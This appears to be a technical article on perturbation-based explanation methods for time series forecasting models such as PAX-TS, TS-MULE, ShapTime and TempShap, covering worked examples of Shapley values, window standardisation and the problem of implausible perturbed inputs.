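When the analyst raises the mean, every input and every forecast value rise by the same amount, and the Euclidean distance is that amount times √b. So the score for the forecast's mean, maximum or value at any step is 1/√b in every dataset, or 0.22 for a 20-step window. When the analyst raises the variance, the score for the forecast's maximum is (maximum − μ) / (σ√b). This score depends only on how far the maximum is above the window's mean, and the analyst can calculate it from the original forecast.

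Even a trend change can have an effect that doesn't depend on the network. If the window is a straight line from 100 to 138, making it 10% steeper while keeping the first value fixed multiplies every distance from 100 by 1.1. This leaves the standardised values unchanged, so the new forecast must be 1.1 times the old one minus 10. In a window with noise or a seasonal pattern, a trend change alters the standardised values, so the response also depends on the network.

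In one PAX-TS example, Kreuzer and colleagues applied their method to iTransformer, another transformer network, forecasting daily store transactions. They found that adjusting the input's mean, variance or trend appeared to raise the forecast's maximum more effectively than raising the input's maximum. If their iTransformer standardised each window, the scores for the mean and variance follow from the formulas above and are not evidence about how the model forecasts transactions.

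It probably did. According to *How Much Can Time-related Features Enhance Time Series Forecasting?* (2024), almost all recent models use this kind of standardisation, and *Transformer Modeling for Both Scalability and Performance in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) counts it among the most widely used preprocessing steps for transformer forecasters. The seven forecasters that Kreuzer and colleagues tested differ in this respect:

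| Forecaster | What it does to each window | Guaranteed response |
|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | Repeats the last value | f(ax + c) = a f(x) + c |
| DLinear | No standardisation | None |
| SegRNN | Subtracts the last value, then adds it back | f(x + c) = f(x) + c |
| iTransformer, TimeMixer, MultiPatchFormer | Probably standardises it | f(ax + c) = a f(x) + c, if so |
| TimesFM | Probably standardises it | f(ax + c) = a f(x) + c, if so |

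DLinear splits the window into a moving average and a remainder, and applies a separate linear layer to each. Toner and Darlow (2024) proved in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* that this is equivalent to linear regression with unrestricted coefficients, so DLinear's responses to level and spread are learned. *SegRNN* (2023) describes a recurrent network that subtracts only the window's last value, which fixes its response to a change in level but not to a change in spread.

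TimesFM is a *time series foundation model*, which its developers trained on many series so that it could forecast new ones without retraining. The evidence about how it standardises its input is indirect. The *Cisco Time Series Model Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that follows TimesFM's design and standardises with the mean and standard deviation of the first 32 points. *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* (2023), which introduced TimesFM, gives an example in which the model reads its input in blocks of 32 steps, so a 20-step window would not fill one block. Other time series foundation models, such as those in *Investigating the effects of the patch size in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), update the statistics with each block. The same identity holds under either scheme because all the statistics move with the window.

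Standardisation also restricts the maps. If adding 1 to every input adds 1 to the forecast, the effects of small changes to the individual inputs, per unit of change, must sum to 1. Toner and Darlow proved that each row of a linear forecaster's coefficients sums to 1 whether the model standardises the window or subtracts its last value. Neither design could produce the two-coefficient forecaster, whose coefficients sum to 0.9.

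The standardisation step produces a recognisable map even before the network has learned anything useful. If g returns zero for every window, a standardising forecaster predicts the window's mean, and its map is positive everywhere. SegRNN would repeat the last value if its network returned zero, so its map would show a vertical band at the end of the window. An analyst who finds either pattern should compare it with the map produced by a zero output before treating it as something the network learned.

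Standardising each window separately can reduce forecast error. Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, trained the same transformer with different kinds of scaling and tested it on dates and users that were not in the training data. On electricity data, with a week of hourly input and a one-day horizon, the mean squared error was 23.55 when all windows shared one mean and standard deviation, and 0.93 when each window had its own. On road traffic, the same change raised the error from 6.51 to 7.30. Berthelier and colleagues point out that removing level and scale can discard useful information. For example, a forecaster that standardises its input cannot learn that demand stops growing near the grid's capacity, because a busy week and a quiet week with the same shape become identical inputs. Some designs, such as Non-Stationary Transformers,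 pass the original mean and standard deviation back to the network, so the identity no longer has to hold.

### The benchmark and its six patterns

Kreuzer and colleagues tested PAX-TS on seven forecasters and ten datasets, always with 20 input steps and 20 forecast steps. The datasets ranged from hourly to yearly, and four had several channels. Each result is an average over three random states. TimeMixer, MultiPatchFormer and iTransformer forecast significantly better than the naive model overall, but no forecaster beat it by much on the Covid, exchange rate or illness data.

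They made a map for each of the six forecasters other than the naive one on every dataset, and sorted the 60 maps into classes. They also computed a normalised error by dividing each model's mean absolute error and mean squared error by those of the naive forecast and averaging the two ratios. A value of 1 means the model is no better than the naive forecast.

| Pattern | What the map looks like | Maps | Normalised error |
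|---|---|---|---|
| Bipolar regions | Separate areas of positive and negative scores | 5 | 0.29 |
| Diagonals | Diagonal lines across the whole input window | 12 | 0.42 |
| Diagonals at the end | Diagonals over the last season only | 6 | 0.46 |
| Other | Mixed or noisy | 5 | 0.71 |
| Last step | A vertical line at the last input step | 24 | 0.96 |
| Fully correlated | Almost all positive or almost all negative | 8 | 0.97 |

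Diagonals usually indicate a seasonal pattern, because each forecast step depends on an input a fixed number of steps earlier. The clearest example is the monthly rainfall data from Mumbai. MultiPatchFormer's map has diagonals across the whole window, with strong positive scores linking input steps 4 and 16 to forecast steps 8 and 20. Forecast step 8 is the 28th month from the start of the window, so these inputs are the same calendar month two years and one year earlier. For forecast step 20, they are three and two years earlier. SegRNN's map shows that its forecast depends mostly on the last input month. Its mean absolute error was 0.80, more than twice MultiPatchFormer's 0.37 but below the naive forecast's 1.1.

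This comparison is persuasive because both models forecast the same series, and a forecaster that relies on last month's rainfall will fail to predict the monsoon. SegRNN subtracts the last value, which makes that value its default forecast and may have contributed to its map. Seven of SegRNN's ten maps show the last-step pattern, more than for any other forecaster.

### Whether the patterns indicate accuracy

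Kreuzer and colleagues conclude that the patterns indicate performance, but most of the differences between the classes could come from the datasets. For example, the class with diagonals at the end consists of the six maps for the store transactions, one for each forecaster.

The low error for bipolar regions has a similar cause. Four of the five bipolar maps come from M4 Hourly, a set of hourly series from a forecasting competition, where the models' normalised errors were about 0.11 to 0.12. The fifth is DLinear's map on the illness data, where its error was about 1.0, which raises the class average to 0.29, a value far from all five errors. A model could also do well on M4 Hourly without the bipolar pattern, as TimesFM had diagonals there and an error of about 0.15.

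At the other end of the ranking, 16 of the 24 last-step maps come from the daily weather, yearly M4 and exchange rate data, where no model reduced the naive forecast's error by more than about 12%. If the last value is already close to the best available forecast, a good forecaster should rely on it. On the exchange rates, the five models with the last-step pattern roughly matched the naive forecast, while TimesFM had supposedly favourable diagonals but the largest error of any model.

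Comparisons within a dataset give more support to the idea in some cases. On ETTh1, an hourly electricity dataset, the four forecasters with diagonals had normalised errors of about 0.36 to 0.38, compared with about 0.51 for the other two. Even on the rainfall data, though, the pattern was no guarantee. TimesFM's map has diagonals, yet its mean squared error of 1.3 was slightly higher than SegRNN's 1.2. (TimesFM has since improved. In *It's TIME* (2026), a newer benchmark, version 1.0 has a scaled error of 0.788 and version 2.5 has 0.669.)

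The naive forecast is also easy to beat on seasonal data. It appears to be the plain version, which repeats the last value and so predicts a wet winter from a wet September. A model that has learned the yearly cycle will beat it and will tend to have diagonals in its map, so the diagonals are linked to a low normalised error. *It's TIME* divides errors by those of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. A model would have to learn more than the yearly cycle to beat that forecast.

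Finally, Kreuzer and colleagues define the classes visually, describing each in a few words without a numerical rule for assigning maps. They do not report whether a second person sorted the maps independently or whether the sorter knew the models' errors. This matters most for mixed maps, where the choice between "diagonals" and "other" can change which average a result counts toward. A stricter test would measure the share of each map's total score that lies on the seasonal diagonals and check whether forecasters with a higher share are more accurate on the same dataset.

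## Replacing or removing parts of the window

Small shifts measure sensitivity. To measure dependence, the analyst overwrites part of the window with a replacement value and records how far the forecast moves:

score of a part = f(window) − f(window with that part replaced)

A positive score means the actual values gave a higher forecast than the replacement values did. The score depends on the replacement values and on which other inputs remain to compensate for the removed ones.

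### One input at a time

Nixtla offers this calculation as an "intervention explanation" for TimeGPT, its time series foundation model. In a retail example, TimeGPT takes 365 days of a store's demand, price, promotions and temperature, and forecasts the next 14 days. The software replaces one covariate at a time with its historical average, or with its most common value if it is categorical, and runs the forecast again. A seven-day promotion raises the forecast by an average of about one unit. Over the same days, the store's price lowers it by about one unit and the temperature by about 0.63.

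These numbers measure dependence, although Nixtla describes them as sensitivities. The price score compares the forecast at the store's actual price with the forecast at its average price, and does not give the effect of charging a dollar more. Any input that equals its replacement value scores zero, however heavily the forecaster relies on it. If the store had charged its average price that week, for example, the price would have scored zero even if a discount would have doubled the forecast.

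How the data are coded also matters. If promotions are a category, the most common value is probably "no promotion", which is a sensible comparison. If the same information is stored as 0 and 1, and promotions ran on one day in ten, the average is 0.1, a value no actual day can have.

Zero is the simplest replacement value. On standardised data it equals the training mean, but in original units it is often far outside the normal range. A mean is less extreme, though it can still distort the input to a forecaster that standardises each window internally. For example, replacing the peak in the window 100, 104, 150, 102 and 98 with the window's mean of 110.8 reduces the standard deviation from 19.7 to 4.4, so every standardised value changes. The 104 moves from 0.35 standard deviations below the mean to 0.24 above it. The score for the peak therefore includes the effect of rescaling the other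 four values.

Replacing a longer stretch can also create abrupt changes at its edges. *ShapeX* (2025), which explains time series classifiers, notes that this often happens when a segment is filled with zeros or an average, and that the changes may keep the segment's influence from disappearing completely. An analyst can instead fill the gap with learned or conditional values, or use a forecaster that accepts incomplete input. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) presents one designed to predict from subsets of its inputs.

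### TS-MULE: random segments and a linear model

TS-MULE removes several parts of the window at once, and estimates the contribution of each from many such trials. It adapts LIME to forecasters in five steps:

1. Divide the window into segments.
2. Draw random *masks*, each of which keeps some segments and removes the others.
3. Fill the removed segments with replacement values and run the forecaster on each altered window.
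4. Fit a linear model that predicts the forecast from the mask, using a 1 for each kept segment and a 0 for each removed one. Altered windows that are closer to the original get more weight.
5. Use each segment's coefficient as its score.

For the two-coefficient forecaster with a window of 90 and 100 and a replacement value of zero, the four possible masks give forecasts of 87, 60, 27 and 0. The linear model fits them exactly, with coefficients of 60 for the last value and 27 for the earlier one. These coefficients match the one-at-a-time scores because the forecaster is linear.

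*TS-MULE* focuses mostly on the first step, dividing the series into segments. An image has visible regions to use as segments, but a time series has no obvious places to cut, and equal segments may split a meaningful event in two. The simplest alternative makes segments longer towards the present. Three others use the *matrix profile*, which records the distance between each short stretch of the series and its closest match elsewhere in the series. The "slopes" version cuts where this distance changes sharply, and two "bins" versions group stretches with similar distances. The last method, SAX, sorts the values into horizontal bands and starts a new segment whenever the series moves into another band.

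The developers tested all six segmentations on two Beijing air quality datasets and one road traffic dataset, with three neural networks on each. They replaced the inputs that each explanation ranked highest with zeros, measured the percentage rise in forecast error, and divided it by the rise from changing randomly chosen inputs. Of the 54 results, 42 were above 1, which is better than chance. Six of the other 12 came from the segmentation whose segments lengthen towards the present. Its last segment covers about half of a 24-hour window, so it cannot distinguish between the most recent hours.

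The five new segmentations in *TS-MULE* beat equal segments in only 12 of 45 individual comparisons. The best of the five for each network and dataset beats equal segments in seven of nine cases, so the paper's conclusion that the new segmentations improve the scores in most cases holds only if one can choose the best one each time. An analyst who cannot pick it in advance would do better to start with equal segments.

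The test also used only zeros as replacement values. The method can also use a mean or an "inverse" value, but the code repository, dbvis-ukon's *Time Series Multivariate and Univariate Local Explanations (TS-MULE)*, lists a larger comparison of these options as still to be done. Kreuzer and colleagues found that TS-MULE's scores varied widely between runs, because the masks are random. When there are few segments, the analyst can avoid this variation by using every possible mask (256 for eight segments).

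### When either input is enough

Suppose a load forecasting model receives temperatures from two weather stations. It predicts 900 megawatts on a mild day and adds 50 if at least one station reports frost. When both do, the forecast is 950. If the analyst replaces either reading with a mild average, the other station still reports frost and the forecast stays at 950. Replacing one reading at a time therefore gives both stations a score of zero, although together they account for 50 megawatts.

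The *Shapley value* avoids this by averaging an input's effect over every order in which the replaced inputs can be restored. Replacing both the northern and southern readings gives 900. Whichever reading is restored first adds 50, and the other then adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each station 25, or half of the total.

In general, let v(S) be the *payoff* when only the inputs in the set S keep their actual values. Here the payoff is the forecast, but it can be any number that the analyst wants to divide up. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is:

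φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second is how much i changes the payoff when the inputs in S are already present. The scores add up to the difference between the payoff with all inputs and the payoff with none, a property called *efficiency*. Inputs that play identical roles get equal scores, and an input that never changes the payoff gets zero.

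One-at-a-time removal considers only the case in which i comes last. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of scoring methods, describes it as an estimate of the Shapley value from a single set of inputs, unbiased when the removed inputs are independent of the rest. But even if the weather stations' temperatures were independent, one-at-a-time removal would give zero and the Shapley value would be 25, because the difference comes from how the forecaster combines the readings.

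Shapley values have a limitation too, because they don't show whether two readings are substitutes or are both necessary. Suppose the forecaster adds 50 megawatts only if *both* stations report frost. Removing either reading now lowers the forecast by 50, so the one-at-a-time scores total 100 for an effect of 50. The Shapley values are still 25 each, which is a sensible division of the credit in both cases. The one-at-a-time scores do distinguish the two cases, so it is worth calculating both kinds of score.

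TS-MULE's linear model gives values in between. In the either-station case, it also gives each reading 25 if all four masks have equal weight. If the mask that removes both readings has a tenth of the weight of each of the others, the coefficients fall to 7.7, because only that mask changes the forecast.

### ShapTime: Shapley values for periods

*ShapTime* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applied the Shapley value to periods of time. Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Time Series Forecasting* (2024), sets out the algorithm. The algorithm divides the data into equal segments, and Zhang recommends no more than 10 or 11 because each added segment doubles the number of sets. For each set, it joins the chosen segments end to end, runs the forecaster on the result and takes the average output as the payoff.

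Cutting segments out of the window removes the need for a replacement value. But it also joins the remaining segments, so Monday night may run straight into Thursday morning. The input becomes shorter too, so the forecasting model has to accept inputs of different lengths.

The payoff may also be a problem. As written, the algorithm divides the sum of the outputs by the length of the joined input, which implies one output per time step. XGBoost, a tree-based model in Zhang's experiments, calculates each output from its own row of data, so its payoff is the average of the outputs in the segments that remain. Suppose the outputs average 10 in the first of two equally long segments and 20 in the second. Keeping both gives 15, and if an empty set counts as zero, the Shapley values are 2.5 and 12.5. The second segment looks five times as important only because its forecasts are higher.

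This casts doubt on one of the main findings. In the two datasets with a trend, the gold price and Tesla's share price, the last segment came out as the most important for all eight models. If the series was rising, a model that calculates each output separately could produce that result whatever it had learned about the past. Zhang found no clear rule in the periodic data, and on solar generation XGBoost's most important segment was the first of the series while an LSTM's was a later one. (An LSTM is a type of recurrent network.)

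*ShapTime* also uses the scores to improve the forecasters, by overwriting the least important segment of the data with the most important one and retraining the models. It reports average improvements of 18% for tree-based models, 20% for recurrent networks and 35% for recurrent networks that process the series in both directions. The comparison is with models trained on the original data, so it is unclear whether copying a random segment would have helped as much.

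### What TS-MULE and ShapTime can do with several channels

Kreuzer and colleagues compared PAX-TS with both methods and called them unsuitable for multivariate data. For TS-MULE, this conflicts with the developers' own work. They tested it on three datasets, all multivariate, and describe it in their repository as an extension of LIME for univariate and multivariate series. In their slides, they also criticise the simpler segmentations for being the same for every channel, which the newer ones are meant to avoid.

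ShapTime also accepts multivariate data, as Zhang points out, but each segment includes all the channels. It can show that last night mattered, but not whether the load or the temperature was the reason.

| Method | Accepts several channels | Scores input channels separately | Scores effects on each forecast channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-MULE | Yes | Yes | Not in the published version |
| ShapTime | Yes | No | No |
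| PAX-TS | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The criticism is right about the question that interests Kreuzer and colleagues, which is how each input channel affects each forecast channel, but it is too broad as a statement about multivariate data. An analyst using TS-MULE could still fit a separate linear model for each forecast channel and step, using the same masks and forecasts.

### Delayed effects and later readings

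When an analyst removes a reading, the next reading of the same channel is the most likely to supply the same information. If the analyst removes the temperature at 18:00, for example, the forecaster still has the one at 19:00. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2023) introduces WinIT, a method designed to deal with this. To score the reading at time a, WinIT measures the effect of removing the channel's readings from a up to the time of the prediction, then subtracts the effect of removing only those from a + 1 up to the same time. The difference is what the reading at a adds when all later readings of that channel are gone. A learned model generates the replacement values from the readings of all channels before time a.

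Leung and colleagues developed WinIT for models that classify a series at every time step. In one of their tests, the correct label changes from 0 to 1 two steps after a spike in the first channel, so a good explanation should pick out the spike. On a scale where 1 is perfect, WinIT scored 0.996. Feature occlusion, which replaces one reading at a time with a random value, scored 0.005. A variant of occlusion with more realistic replacement values also scored 0.005, although it scored 0.944 when the label changed at the same moment as the spike.

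The failure probably has more to do with when these methods look for an effect than with removing one reading at a time. WinIT adds up effects on several later predictions, and its accuracy rose substantially as this range grew from one step to three, just enough to cover the delay. A forecaster's outputs all come after its inputs, so an analyst who checks every step of the horizon already covers such delays. Subtracting the effect of the later readings is still useful for forecasts.

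However, WinIT removes readings in only one order, from the latest backwards. If frost at either 18:00 or 19:00 is enough to add 50 megawatts, removing the 19:00 reading alone does not change the forecast, while removing both lowers it by 50. WinIT therefore attributes all 50 megawatts to the 18:00 reading, whereas the Shapley value would attribute 25 to each.

*WinTSR* (Islam and Fox, 2025) introduced a simpler method and tested it on forecasting models. The method first replaces all channels at one time step with random values and measures how much the forecast changes. It then replaces each cell separately and multiplies the cell's effect by the normalised effect of its time step, so a cell scores highly only if both effects are large.

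Islam and Fox ranked 11 explanation methods on electricity and traffic data, using 96 hours of input to forecast the next 24. A method ranked higher if the forecast changed more when they masked its highest-scoring cells, and less when they kept only those cells. WinTSR came first on both datasets. Plain one-at-a-time replacement came second on both, ahead of several methods that require training an extra model, and WinIT came fifth and eighth. The multiplication seems to help, but it cannot solve the problem of substitutes. With the two weather stations, removing the whole time step changes the forecast by 50 megawatts, but each cell's own effect is zero, so the product is also zero.

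### TempShap: a Shapley value for every cell

TempShap, by Zhao and colleagues, computes Shapley values for individual cells, each being one channel at one time step, and replaces removed cells with the channel's training mean. Unlike ShapTime, it separates the channels as well as the time steps, and it gives each forecast step its own set of scores. In a synthetic test, the target depended on one channel at steps 8 to 11 of the window and on another at steps 16 to 19. The average positions of the two channels' scores were 9.7 and 17.0, close to the true centres of 9.5 and 17.5.

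The payoff is not the forecast but the forecast's squared error with a minus sign, so a cell gets a positive score if including it made the forecast more accurate. This requires the actual outcome. As an example, take the two-coefficient forecaster with a window of 90 and 100, and a training mean of 95:

| Cells kept | Forecast | Payoff if the outcome is 88 | Payoff if the outcome is 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
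| Neither | 85.5 | −6.25 | −2.25 |
| Last value only | 88.5 | −0.25 | −20.25 |
| Earlier value only | 84.0 | −16.00 | 0.00 |
| Both | 87.0 | −1.00 | −9.00 |

If the outcome is 88, the Shapley values are 10.5 for the last value and −5.25 for the earlier one, but if it is 84, they are −13.5 and 6.75. The signs reverse even though the window, the forecaster and the forecast are the same. TempShap can therefore explain past error but not a live forecast, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. An analyst who needs a live explanation can use the forecast itself as the payoff, which gives 3 and −1.5 here whatever the outcome. Across nine combinations of dataset and model, this change moved the average position of the scores by at most 0.3 time steps, although it changed the top-ranked channel in one case.

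A window with 336 cells has too many possible sets of cells to try them all, so TempShap samples random orders. It starts with every cell replaced, restores the cells one at a time in a random order, and records how much each one changes the payoff. Then it does the same in reverse order and averages the two results. Sampling more pairs of orders gives a better estimate.

For a linear forecaster, a single pair, meaning an order and its reverse, gives the exact Shapley values. Restoring a cell changes the squared error by a fixed amount plus a separate term for each cell already restored. Every other cell comes before it in exactly one of the two orders, so averaging them gives each term half its weight, as the Shapley value does. For nonlinear forecasters, pairing usually reduces the sampling error. With an LSTM on the Jena weather data, one pair left a relative error of 22%, compared with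 60% for two unrelated orders. With a transformer on exchange rates, pairing didn't help, and both errors were above 160%.

Zhao and colleagues tested other replacement values. Averaging over values drawn from the data, instead of using the mean, moved the average position of the scores by at most 1.4 time steps. Conditional imputation moved it by about one step or less in eight of the nine cases and by three steps in the other. This is weak evidence that the replacement value doesn't matter, because most of the time profiles were nearly flat. The average position of a flat profile is the middle of the window, no matter how the individual scores change.

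### The redundancy test

To test how TempShap handles substitutes, Zhao and colleagues created data with eight channels. Two were equally noisy copies of the signal that drove the target, and the other six were noise. The *joint value* of the pair is the accuracy lost when both copies are replaced at once. They then calculated how much of this value each method credited to the pair, over ten random seeds:

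| Correlation between the copies | TempShap | Leave-one-out | PAX-TS (share of its total score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 104% | 50% | 53% |
| 0.80 | 109% | 42% | 43% |
| 0.20 | 72% | 84% | 46% |

*Leave-one-out* is one-at-a-time removal with the same error-based payoff. It scores 50% rather than zero at a correlation of 0.98, as one would expect if the forecaster averages the two copies. Replacing one copy with its mean then leaves half of the signal, so the forecast misses by half as much as it would with both replaced, and the squared error is a quarter as large. Each copy therefore gets a quarter of the joint value, and the pair gets half. The Shapley value also counts the case in which one copy is restored while the other is still missing, which recovers three quarters of the joint value. Averaging the two cases gives each copy half of the joint value, or 100% for the pair.

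PAX-TS scores do not add up to a change in accuracy, so the table instead shows the share of the total PAX-TS score that falls on the two copies. An even split across the eight channels would give the pair 25%, so at 53% PAX-TS did pick them out, and the figure does not mean that it missed half of their value. The share also changes little with the correlation, which suggests that it carries almost no information about redundancy.

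At a correlation of 0.20, the difference between TempShap and leave-one-out is not meaningful because their results varied so much between seeds (standard deviations of 47 and 32 percentage points). This fits the idea that the gap at high correlations comes from redundancy.

TempShap's result can exceed 100% because the efficiency property fixes only the total over all the cells. The share given to any two channels also depends on how the analyst divides the window. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with whole channels instead of cells as inputs, the exact Shapley values gave the pair 347% of its joint value and split the credit unevenly between two equally informative copies. They note that the sets of inputs differ in this version, and that replacing a channel's entire history while leaving its near-copy in place produces a window far from any in the data.

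## Why implausible inputs give misleading explanations

Training reduces a forecaster's errors on the training windows but does little to constrain its response to very different windows. Many perturbations produce such windows, so the resulting scores may describe behaviour that does not affect the forecasts people see.

### What makes a perturbed series implausible

A *plausible perturbation* yields a series that the data-generating process could have produced. A perturbation can fail this test in several ways:

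- *A jump where the data are smooth.* A reading of 0 °C in the middle of a 25 °C afternoon is implausible, although both temperatures are common over a year.
- *A broken cycle.* Filling a whole day of electricity load with the weekly mean removes the overnight low and the evening peak.
- *A value outside physical limits*, such as negative rainfall or a load above the grid's capacity.
- *One channel moved while a channel tied to it stays put.* The Jena weather record contains both the air temperature and the potential temperature, which is the temperature the air would reach at a standard pressure. At constant pressure, neither can change without the other.

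A range check catches only impossible values. It misses inputs in which every value may be ordinary but the combination is wrong. The same problem occurs in tables of personal data, where a common way to score a variable is to shuffle its values between people. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) points out that shuffling pregnancy status makes a model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) adds the examples of retired children and people who left school before they were born. These combinations are easy to spot in a table, but an implausible time series is harder to recognise. *Explaining time series classifiers through meaningful perturbation and optimisation* (Meng, Wagner and Triguero, 2023) notes that filling part of a series with zeros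 or neighbouring averages can take it outside the training distribution less visibly than a similar edit to a photograph.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem geometrically. If d hidden quantities generate n inputs with little noise, the inputs must satisfy n − d constraints, and the data lie on a d-dimensional surface called the *data manifold*. For example, if 24 hourly temperatures depend almost entirely on the day's average and the size of its swing, there are 22 constraints. Changing one temperature by itself breaks some of them.

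Another kind of implausibility appears only when the analyst compares windows. A forecaster in use takes a sliding window as input, so the load at 19:00 on Tuesday appears in many successive inputs. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) argues that attacks designed one window at a time can give the same moment contradictory values, which nobody could produce by tampering with the real data. This doesn't matter for explaining a single forecast, but it does if an analyst perturbs successive windows separately and then treats the results as forecasts from one altered history.

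### Two forecasters that agree on all real data

Take two load sensors, x₁ and x₂, whose readings were equal in every training window. Here are two possible forecasters:

f = x₁

g = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂)

The bracket in g is zero whenever the sensors agree, so f and g make identical forecasts on all real data. They respond differently only when a perturbation separates the sensors:

| Change to the input | Change in f | Change in g |
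|---|---|---|
| Raise both by 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Raise x₁ alone by 1 | +1 | +11 |
| Raise x₂ alone by 1 | 0 | −10 |

f and g have the same error on every training window, whether the multiplier is 10 or 1,000. In a linear forecaster with coefficients w₁ and w₂, only the sum w₁ + w₂ affects the training error. Each step of ordinary gradient descent changes both coefficients by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value. Two training runs can therefore produce identical forecasts but different explanations. A penalty on large coefficients would pull both towards 0.5, but the scores would then reflect the penalty and still would not show which sensor matters.

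Real sensors rarely agree exactly. If the readings differ by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.1, the extra term in g adds 10² × 0.1² = 1 to the mean squared error, and training may well remove the term. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the term adds only 0.01, which would be hard to notice if the forecaster's other errors are much larger. The argument is therefore strongest for nearly identical inputs.

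Neighbouring time steps in a smooth series often have nearly identical values too. If x₁ is the latest value and x₂ the one before it, g extends the latest slope ten steps into the future, which is a sensible way to forecast a slowly changing series. Raising only x₁ by 1 creates a much steeper slope than any in the data. The forecast does change by 11 in response, but the series never makes such a jump.

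*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) tests several explanation methods on a pair of forecasters like these. One uses only the later of two values. The other adds a multiple of a difference that is always zero in the data. The scores for the earlier value were:

| Method | Later value only | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP | 0.00 | 0.20 |
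| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.80 |

Four gradient-based methods also went from zero to between 0.20 and 0.25. Gradients correspond to infinitely small perturbations, so making a perturbation smaller does not solve the problem if the data never vary in its direction.

The paper treats zero as the correct score for the earlier value in both forecasters, because that value adds nothing once the later one is known. But when one value exactly determines the other, the same is true of the later value once the earlier one is known. By this criterion both should score zero, which would leave the forecast unexplained. The safer conclusion is that these methods can give different explanations for forecasters that make identical forecasts on every real window.

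If an audit fills removed inputs with random draws from the dataset, a company could train its model to pass while still treating men and women much as before. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars, then trained it further with a penalty on its dependence on sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. Shapley values computed with random draws gave sex a score of zero in the penalised version. Filling the removed inputs with values likely for that person produced similar explanations for both versions.

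### How models extrapolate

Even without near-copies, a model may behave badly where it has little or no data. Hooker and Mentch tested this with ten inputs and a known linear formula. (Zhou joined them as third author on a later version, *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*.) The first five inputs had coefficients of 1, and the other five had 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 observations, then scored each input by shuffling its values and measuring the rise in error.

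When all the inputs were independent, the three kinds of model ranked them correctly. Hooker and Mentch then gave the first two inputs a correlation of 0.9. The random forests and neural networks ranked these two above three other inputs that had the same coefficient, and often above the input with a coefficient of 1.2. The linear models still ranked everything correctly. More training data removed the error when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

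The error came from regions with no training data. When two inputs are strongly correlated, the training points lie along a diagonal, but shuffling one input scatters the test points across the whole square. A random forest predicts by averaging training outcomes from nearby regions, and in an empty corner the nearest data may come from either end of the diagonal. Shuffling an input can therefore change the prediction a great deal even if the true outcome does not depend on that input. A linear model continues in a straight line outside the data, so its coefficients mean the same thing there. This helps only if the data determine the coefficients, which they do at a correlation of 0.9 but not when two sensors always agree.

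This bias is the opposite of the one in the TempShap redundancy test, where removing one input at a time gave two near-copies only half of their joint value. Correlated inputs can therefore score too high or too low, so an analyst cannot correct the scores by raising or lowering them all.

In another test by Frye and colleagues, the model could identify outliers perfectly among records with 20 inputs. In a normal record, all the inputs were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five readings showed the opposite value from the rest, so a correct explanation should give those five the highest scores. With random replacement values, a quarter of the explanations did not do so at the lowest noise level, and two-thirds did not at the highest. The error rate was far lower with replacement values that fitted the remaining readings.

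The random replacements mixed zeros and ones within a record, which is what made a record an outlier, so the calculation compared a real outlier with artificial ones. The same problem could arise when explaining a load forecaster that has learned to recognise a power cut. If setting the load in any evening hour to zero triggers the forecaster's response to a power cut, every evening hour will look important on an ordinary day.

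### A regular spike that looks important

*Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (Enguehard, 2023) uses a drawing to show how breaking a pattern can mislead. The series in the drawing has evenly spaced spikes, the last larger than the others. The larger spike might matter, but an ordinary one in the middle is probably unimportant because it only repeats the pattern. Blurring the ordinary spike or replacing it with an average, however, leaves a conspicuous gap. If the model responds to the gap, the explanation will wrongly mark the spike as important. Replacing the spike with another ordinary one would hardly change the prediction.

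Blurring fails here because it uses only nearby values. The other spikes show that a spike belongs at this point, but they are further away. Widening the blur brings in more of the flat stretches between spikes and still does not recreate the missing spike.

In an illustrative example, hourly load stays at 100 for three days except for one spike of 172 each day. The model forecasts tomorrow's spike by averaging the last three, which gives 172. Replacing the middle spike with the window's mean of 103 lowers the forecast by 23, while replacing it with a typical spike of 172 changes nothing. Whether a score based on the first replacement is wrong depends on the model and the question.

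Both results are correct for this forecaster, which does read the middle spike. The 23 measures the difference between having a spike and having none, while the zero means this spike was no higher or lower than usual. Someone who wants to know what was unusual about this week's data needs the zero. The 23 would mislead them, because it would appear in every ordinary week.

A nonlinear forecaster could respond even more strongly to the gap. If a missing morning peak was a reliable sign of a public holiday in the training data, removing the peak could lower the forecast for a whole day. The analyst would then attribute the effect of a holiday to the peak.

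### Small changes can be implausible too

Even a change of 1% can be unrealistic, as research on *adversarial perturbations*, small changes designed to make a model fail, shows. The fast gradient sign method moves every value in the input up or down by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the model's error. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Learn from Adversarial Examples* that applying this method to a forecaster's input leaves a sawtooth pattern that looks quite unlike the original series. They also note that changing every value is more visible in a time series than in an image.

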